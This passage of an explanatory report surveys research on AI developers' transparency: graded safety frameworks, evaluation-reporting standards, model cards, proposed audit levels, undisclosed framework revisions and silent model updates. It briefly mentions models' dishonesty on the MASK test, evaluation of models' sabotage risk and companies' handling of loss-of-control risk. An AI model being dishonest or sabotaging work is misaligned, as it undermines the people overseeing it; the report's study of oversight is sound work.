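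Wan and colleagues put more weight on each company's own priorities. They reason that if industry-wide pressures decided everything, companies would have similar scores, yet on many topics one company disclosed nearly everything and another nothing. This argument is persuasive for pairs such as Writer and Mistral, but they may underestimate how much harder disclosure is for some companies than for others. IBM could describe its training data in detail partly because it had avoided using customers' prompts and new human-generated data. A developer that relies heavily on both, and is fighting copyright claims, would find the same points harder to earn even if it cared just as much about transparency.

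Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics. For training data, the EU's AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary, whether or not it has signed the code. They wrote their 2025 data indicators to match the official template for that summary, so they expect the law to affect scores from the 2026 edition onwards.

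## Expert grading of safety frameworks and evaluation reports

A company can earn points on the transparency index for a weak safety framework, or for a test result that nobody outside the company can interpret. Several groups of researchers have therefore graded these documents against fixed criteria. Most grades were low. Frameworks left out basic parts of risk management, and reports on dangerous-capability tests rarely gave enough detail for an outsider to judge the tests.

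### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, produced the most detailed grading of frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) grades the frameworks of the twelve companies that kept their Seoul summit promise to publish one. Its 65 criteria come from a 2025 proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. The proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, so the graders were partly applying their own idea of good risk management.

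The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the people who do this work. Each criterion has a checklist. One, for example, covers whether the company states the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk. The company can give a figure, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, or describe a scenario.

Graders could give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% for each criterion. One researcher graded the first three areas and another graded governance. Two more then checked that the grading was consistent across companies. A definite commitment earned a higher grade than a phrase such as "we may consider". The study gives quotations and reasons for all 780 grades, so readers can dispute any of them.

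The invented framework for attacks on water utilities would score fairly well on some criteria because it includes a test, a trigger and the safeguards that follow. It would score badly on accepted harm because it doesn't define how many shut-down utilities would be too many. Raising the trigger from five networks to 15 might not change the grade. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

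Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, got 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
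| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that copies the best-graded practice for every criterion. It scores 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. They could improve most in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive in charge of risk, but the median for that criterion was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 39%, which suggests that the whole industry lacks good methods.

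No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies addressed the danger of people losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

The exact ranking deserves less weight than these gaps. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third. Anthropic and OpenAI's lead is more convincing because they also tied for the most points among large frontier developers on the transparency index's risk and safeguard questions.

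The study graded Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 rather than the later document written for California's law, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. The highest score therefore doesn't show how much a regulator could enforce. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is part of what makes a framework useful to outsiders.

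### What STREAM requires

Frameworks describe the tests a company plans to run, and model reports describe the results. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria for such reports, divided into six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest. The information must be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. A statement from an independent party can replace sensitive details.

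Suppose a company publishes only the sentence "the model scored 60% on a biology test". McCaslin and colleagues use the same figure to argue that a raw score can't be interpreted without a comparison. The table adds invented details for each group of STREAM criteria, though the 60% threshold and the undergraduates' score follow the standard's sample text.

| STREAM group | What the fuller report adds | What a reader can conclude |
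|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test covers laboratory troubleshooting. The worry is a small group with undergraduate training trying to make a known pathogen. The company decided in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level help. It prints a sample question. | The score is on the threshold, so it doesn't rule out the danger. |
| Construction and scoring | There are 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two microbiologists wrote the answers and two others checked them. | Guessing would score about 25%. Errors in the answer key are less likely. |
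| Elicitation, or how testers got the model to perform | Testers used the released version with its safety filter on and no web search. The filter blocked 20 questions, which counted as wrong. | The model answered 60 of the remaining 80 correctly, or 75%. The headline score partly measures the filter. |
| Performance | The 95% confidence interval is 50–70%. A second run without the filter scored 75%, with an interval of 67–83%. | Without the filter, the model is above the threshold. |
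| Baseline | With eight hours and internet access, undergraduates averaged 60% and virologists 72%. | Without the filter, the model does about as well as experts on this test. |
| Interpretation | The company adds safeguards and says which results would have changed its mind. It forecasts the next model's score, reports that staff had two weeks to study the results, and describes one adviser's disagreement. | Readers can judge whether the decision follows from the evidence and whether the company rushed it. |

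For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the 95% confidence interval has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the first result could come from a model somewhat below or above the threshold. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin.

The sentence on its own suggested a borderline result, but the full report describes a model that scores at expert level and a filter that restricts it. That might reassure a customer who uses the model through the company's own service, but it should not reassure anyone worried about theft of the weights. The report does not show whether the model would help someone in a real laboratory.

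### STREAM applied to three real reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were more detailed than most. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

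There are 23 criteria when alternatives, such as human and automated grading, are merged. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23, and at least one fully met eight. Individual tests did worse. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19. OpenAI's reporting varied within a single document, from 11 of 20 for one test to eight of 22 for another.

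None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample questions, didn't fully describe how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and didn't specify what results would have overturned their conclusions. The missing sample questions matter most for private tests. For example, Anthropic reported a score on 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a difficult procedure.

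Two other omissions changed how dangerous a model looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. The test's designers later ran a harder version that required finding every correct answer instead of one, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

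The three reports came out before STREAM, so their grades are a baseline for measuring uptake and can't show whether developers have used the standard since. Grading the same companies' newer reports would be a simple test. NIST has been drafting its own guidance on benchmark evaluations, and some developers may prefer to wait for it.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM concentrates on how a test worked. Audit Cards cover the circumstances around it, such as who did the testing and who paid. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up the format from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It has six fields:

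- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, and what would make the result obsolete
- how they tested it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections.

Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limitations of their work. In the 60% example, an Audit Card would show whether the testers were company staff or outside virologists, and whether they had two days or two months to do the testing.

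Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from zero to two, and the average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest for disclosing limitations (1.30). Among the six fields, scores were highest for what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15). None of the reports described what would make its findings obsolete. Four Google reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting was inconsistent even within one company.

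Rules and guidance had similar gaps. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, only two required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covered every element of an Audit Card except this one. NIST wrote the framework before Audit Cards existed, so the overlap is not evidence that NIST adopted them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects public test results and builds the cards automatically, to avoid giving evaluators another form to fill in. The full framework covers five stages: designing a test, preparing to run it, running it, maintaining it and publishing the results. Evaluators don't have to complete every field. The software flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported a result and whether two results are comparable.

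A card also identifies the exact test behind each score. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The card shows that this score is the accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. A reader who saw only the claim could easily have assumed that it covered all of MATH.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the cards to 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

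Evaluation Cards are easier to adopt because they can cover a developer that has never heard of them. Thirty organisations had contributed the underlying results. STREAM and Audit Cards depend on people to fill in the fields, and Ghosh and colleagues note that earlier documentation of this kind was not widely adopted. But the software behind Evaluation Cards can collect only published information, so it won't find the unreported settings of a private biology test.

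| Format | Proposed by | Main subject | Result when applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | No report met seven of 23 criteria |
| Audit Cards | Staufer and colleagues | Evaluators, access and independence | Average of 0.86 out of two |
| Evaluation Cards | Ghosh and colleagues | Public benchmark results of all kinds | 96.5% of results lacked a basic setting |

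### Model cards and the charge of safetywashing

When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up most control over what people do with the model. The model card on the download page may be the only safety information users see. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 came with an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model.

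Chae and colleagues found that developers often relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" in safety sections, without saying how they had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Developers also rarely explained in model cards how they had used other models to build the new one, for example to generate its training data. A company that builds on such a model can't tell where its tendency to refuse certain requests came from, or whether it will still refuse them after further training.

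The amount of safety-related wording depended mainly on who made the model. The model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so user demand doesn't seem to be pushing developers to write better model cards. These figures come partly from a keyword search, which can't distinguish a proper test from a passing mention, so they probably overstate the safety content of some cards.

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card covering a model's origins, its safety training and the results of realistic tests. They would pair it with a standard use policy and a licence written for AI models. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant such broad rights that developers have little legal room to forbid dangerous uses.

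Developers may publish information elsewhere that they leave out of their model cards. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) graded 26 code-writing models on 20 topics related to ethical sourcing, including consent, wages and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of five when they read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also read the linked papers and other documents. In one case, an automated tool listed a model's energy use as missing, although the technical paper gave a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for training. Wages and working conditions were poorly documented in all the sources they checked.

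This finding complicates STREAM's rule that everything must be in one document. Under that rule, a company that discloses a fact elsewhere gets a lower grade, so a low grade can't by itself prove secrecy. The rule is still sensible for safety information, because readers will probably miss whether the filter was on if they have to search several papers for it.

Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company uses safety language or selected results to look more careful than its evidence justifies. Some of the practices described above fit the term, such as giving a general warning in place of a test result. McCaslin and colleagues add the example of publishing only scores from a model with its safeguards on, which hides what the model could do if somebody removed them. They also cite companies in other industries that deliberately misled the public, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions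 tests.

But the charge of safetywashing implies an intention that these studies can't establish. OpenAI had used the easier virology test before the test's designers published the harder version as their recommended method. Google DeepMind left out expert scores, which made Gemini's results look less worrying, but the company may have been following its usual format. Better evidence would be an internal record showing that a company knew about a bad result and published only the good ones.

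### From reading documents to auditing companies

Graders of public documents never see such records and can't tell whether a company follows what it has written. Stelling and colleagues say their method may underrate a careful company with a brief framework and overrate one that breaks detailed promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its evaluation results. Someone has to look inside a company to find out whether it follows its framework, and lawmakers have mostly been reluctant to require that.

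*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence the audit supports.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What the audit can support | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
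|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Limited confidence about one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Possible; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Moderate confidence about systems and company practices | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
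| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to pursue any concern | High confidence, including about subtle errors | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making as a whole | Confidence that the company isn't seriously deceiving the auditors | Not yet possible |

An AAL-1 auditor could give the model in the 60% example a private biology test with the filter switched off. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but would often miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier systems and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers.

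They want auditors to study the whole company because a correct finding about one product can still mislead. A public chatbot may be well protected while an internal version has fewer safeguards or the servers that store the weights are easy to break into. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change.

Practice fell far short of this in late 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the few with more access worked under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

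Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, has founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, January 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank than an auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business if audits became normal.

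### Objections on cost, access and confidentiality

Audits take time from the company's engineers as well as the auditors, and higher levels take more of both. A careful developer could pay for an audit while a competitor skips it and releases a similar model sooner. Brundage and colleagues accept this problem, but reply that companies can reserve the expensive levels for the greatest risks and automate some checks, and that government buyers and insurers could reward audited developers. A large developer can probably afford a few weeks of AAL-1 work. The objection is stronger for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because nobody has carried out an audit at those levels and the cost is unknown.

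Fuller reporting can require little extra work. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many STREAM criteria, and they supply a three-page template. Staufer and colleagues are more cautious and warn that small evaluation teams already work under severe time pressure, so hours spent on a better report may reduce the time for testing.

Deep access for auditors also adds to the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues propose matching access to the level of the audit and letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That would reduce the risk, but auditors would still depend on the developer for access. In current evaluations, developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish.

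Payment can weaken an auditor's independence too. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

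Developers also object that some details must stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues agree, but see this as a reason for audits. An auditor can read the full evidence and publish a summary, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator receive the complete report. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. These precedents are persuasive for trade secrets, because a court can award damages after a leak, but less reassuring for model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, which damages cannot make secret again.

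## Comparisons over time: revised commitments and updated models

Stelling and colleagues gave their highest grade for a safety framework, 34%, to the policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025. Nine months later, Anthropic replaced that policy with what the company calls a comprehensive rewrite, so the grade applies to commitments that are no longer in force. Test results also go out of date when a developer changes a model after testing it. Two studies examined how much outsiders can learn about such changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked whether customers can tell if the model they use is the one in the developer's safety report. In both cases, companies had published a great deal, but often not the details a reader would need to see what had changed.

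### Following a promise from one version to the next

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the frameworks of twelve developers. Nine of these are files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions.

A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each of the older text's commitments in the newer text and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strong it is, what the company will disclose, or what a given result leads to. In the invented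 framework for attacks on water utilities, raising the trigger from 5 networks to 15 would be a material change, but renaming it would not.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision, meaning whatever the company itself had published about what was different. Three real changes illustrate the categories:

- **Announced.** Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a high risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A reader learns which promise changed and in which direction.
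- **Partially announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't tell a reader that the discussions will be less frequent.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. The next version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers the difference.

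The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader of the account alone would miss. It has a strict form, which treats partially announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't. If a revision has *A* announced, *P* partially announced and *S* silent changes, then:

Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

Lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

The rate can be calculated only for companies that have published an account of a revision. xAI published none for any of its four revisions, so it has no rate, even though its readers had less help than any other company's readers.

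### The calculation for one small revision

Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Zhu found 61 commitments and five material changes. Four of the changes weakened a commitment, and one added a new commitment. Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every insertion and deletion marked. It shows all five changes, so the silent revision rate is zero.

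Without the redline, readers would have had only two short descriptions of the policy changes. On its website, Anthropic listed a clearer definition of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and a reminder that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit. In the changelog at the end of the policy, it added a third item, on how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of the dangers from its models, but it didn't say how that use had changed. Neither description mentions a change to the comparison that decides when a Risk Report must include a model that Anthropic uses only internally.

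Three changes are therefore announced, one is partially announced and one is silent. The strict rate is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 / 5, or 20%. With only five changes, reclassifying one would move either rate by up to 20 percentage points.

The redline marks 15 passages, six of them purely editorial, and does not indicate whether a change makes the policy stricter. Anthropic called the changes "mostly clarificatory", while Zhu classed four of the five as weakenings. Readers can at least use the redline to check the wording and decide who is right.

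### What companies left out of their accounts

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of some kind but no redline.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
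| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Companies fully announced 140 of the 392 changes, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The share not fully announced was 64% (95% confidence interval 59–69%).

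These rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the documents. A changelog that covers a whole section in one line will miss more changes if the researcher splits that section into ten commitments instead of two. When Zhu counted sections instead, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The totals also leave out Anthropic's five redlined revisions, which would each have a rate of zero. Nobody has calculated the rate for other regulated documents, such as aircraft manuals or drug labels, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

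Some changes came with no announcement and no new version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with an edited text under the same label, so a citation of "version 1.1" could refer to either text. After one of the edits, the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

### Redlines, itemised changelogs and narrative accounts

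An itemised changelog lists individual changes, while a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in a blog post. For the 19 revisions in the collection, companies published six itemised changelogs and four narrative accounts. Only Anthropic published redlines.

The strict rate was lower for itemised accounts (61%) than for narratives (70%), as one would expect if lists identify more changes than essays. But with only eight revisions, the gap could easily be due to chance. Randomly shuffling the labels "itemised" and "narrative" among the revisions would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

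Listing more items may help more than writing more words. The strict rate tended to fall as the number of listed items rose (correlation −0.58), and its correlation with the number of words was weaker (−0.24). OpenAI listed twelve items and had a strict rate of 57%, while Microsoft listed six and had a rate of 86%. This evidence is also weak, because the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes, which seems a fairer measure of how detailed a list is.

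Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to about 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict reading. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) offered "some of the thinking behind the changes" and explained at length why it had loosened promises to act regardless of what its competitors did. It didn't mention dropping a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published no redline for this version. A redline would have shown that deletion, but it would also have marked almost every line because the rewrite was complete.

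### Do companies hide weaker promises?

Zhu found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Weakenings made up most of the changes in nine of the twelve pairs. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is still 70%.

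The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in one revision, so it doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. If these additions count as changes, about 48% of all material changes weakened a commitment. Companies loosened many of their old commitments while adding many new ones, and counting them doesn't establish which mattered more.

Several of the weakened commitments no longer include a number. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version compares progress only with "historical rates", and the company described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the update. xAI had promised to release only models that were dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It replaced this with a general promise to decide whether each risk is acceptable.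 Outsiders could have used a published MASK score to check whether a model met the old limit, but they can't check the new promise this way.

Under the strict reading, the accounts also did not mention 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared within seven of the eight revisions, though some had very few strengthenings to compare, such as OpenAI's, which had two.

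The lenient rates suggest something milder than the concealment that the strict rates seem to show. Companies completely left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap under the strict reading therefore comes from vaguer descriptions of weakenings, not from more omissions. Under the strict reading, companies were also silent about 62% of new commitments, which they have little reason to hide.

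Zhu considers two explanations and doesn't claim to know anyone's motives. Changelog writers may describe a revision theme by theme and overlook the individual promises under each theme. That would explain why so many details are missing, but not why weakenings are left out more often. Organisations may also prefer to tell outsiders what they have added, which would explain the difference. Both could be true, and the second doesn't require deliberate deception.

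### Explaining a change and listing it

California's SB 53 requires a company to justify any material change to its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both without telling readers which promises it altered. A justification gives the reason for a revision, while a list of changes shows what the company promised before and what it promises now.

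Anthropic's note for version 3.4, published in July 2026, contains good examples of both. In one item, the company states that it will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, so a reader knows exactly what has changed. In another, it revises its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern". That gives a reason but doesn't tell the reader whether a model will now reach the threshold earlier or later. The company in the water example could likewise write that it had revised its trigger in light of better evidence about attackers. This might be true, but it wouldn't tell readers that the trigger had changed from five networks to 15.

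Readers can fill such gaps themselves if they can compare the old text with the new one. They can't easily do this for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for SB 53 and other laws. Anthropic issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the latest has an itemised changelog, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories in March 2026 to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers who didn't save the earlier version can't tell whether the tiers became stricter.

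The withdrawal matters because a large developer can be liable under SB 53 for breaking promises in its legal framework. Anthropic has made changes to these promises harder to check than changes to its voluntary policy, every version of which is still on its website. It also keeps an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of research goals it has completed or substantially changed, and it could keep three more files online with almost no effort.

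It's too early to tell whether SB 53's duty to justify changes has made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed after. There is no sign yet of an improvement, but eight revisions by different companies can't establish that the law had no effect.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work, because software can produce a redline in seconds and the sample framework that METR wrote for the EU code and SB 53 already has a changelog section. The legal risk could be more significant, because a company that weakened a promise would have to say so in writing, and a regulator or plaintiff could later quote the statement.

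A redline alone seems insufficient to satisfy the duty, although Zhu suggests it would do so automatically. As version 3.1 showed, a redline doesn't indicate the direction of a change, and a company could hide one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. A short list with a redline would be more useful than either alone. The EU's AI Office could also calculate the rate for each signatory now, since it receives every update to their frameworks.

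### How reliable the coding is

Zhu designed the study, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. No other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model assisted with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45.

Later checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Claude coded all 710 commitments three more times, and Zhu re-examined every case in which one of these runs disagreed with the existing decision. A further round of blind coding led to a few more corrections. The lenient rate fell more mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, which the strict rate still counts as silent.

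Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes for the same sample. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether a company had announced them, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. The two models matched Zhu about 80% of the time on the distinction behind the strict rate and 94% of the time on the one behind the lenient rate, so neither rate is clearly more reliable. All of these models come from Anthropic, whose own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has released the documents and the coding, so others can repeat the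 work with human coders or different models.

Some of Zhu's decisions are open to argument. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Zhu records that version 2.0 silently replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic would presumably dispute this, since it states in the changelog for that version that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

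A change that is silent in Zhu's sense may still appear in another document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. A determined reader might find the missing detail there, but would first have to know to look for it.

### One name, several models

A developer can change the system that customers use without revising its framework. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects how the system behaves and the developer doesn't disclose it. The developer might retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a safety filter, add a tool, or send some requests to a different model. Current rules mainly concern the model's weights, which most of these changes don't alter.

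Customers' software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that requires the model's name. The name can be a snapshot identifier, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which the developer can redirect to a newer one. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek recorded these in its public release notes, but customers who didn't read the notes could not tell from the name that the model had changed.

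Suppose the company with the invoice-reading service tests its licensed model in March and finds that it misreads 1% of amounts. The company's software uses an alias, which the developer redirects in April to a new model that misreads 3%. The company's log of model versions, which its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor will check, has the same name for both months. With a snapshot identifier, the company could have tested the new model before switching. It would still have to switch eventually, because developers retire old snapshots.

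### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Their scorecard has 29 questions on how a provider names versions, records changes, retires models, links safety evaluations to versions and allows outside monitoring. Some questions are worth more than one point, so the maximum score is 37.

The average score was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI got 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI got 15 each, AI21 Labs 12 and Meta 8. Two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere and AI21 Labs, so their maximum was 35. Cohere scored slightly higher than OpenAI as a share of the points available.

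| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in a model's behaviour in its changelog | 3 of 9 (the paper also gives four) |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |
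| Shows which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes relevant to safety in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9, partly |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Providers were good at publishing information but poor at linking it to the model in use. They were also much better at announcing new models than at recording changes to existing ones. This is understandable, because launches attract customers, while users mostly complain when told about changes such as stricter filters.

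The scorecard measures whether outsiders could find out about an update, not how often silent updates happen. A provider that never changed its models would still lose points for not documenting them. One person did all the scoring. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the providers independently. The scores rely only on public evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a provider keeps poor internal records. Meta's result is especially uncertain, because its API was open only to selected users for part of the study.

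### The chain from a safety report to the model in use

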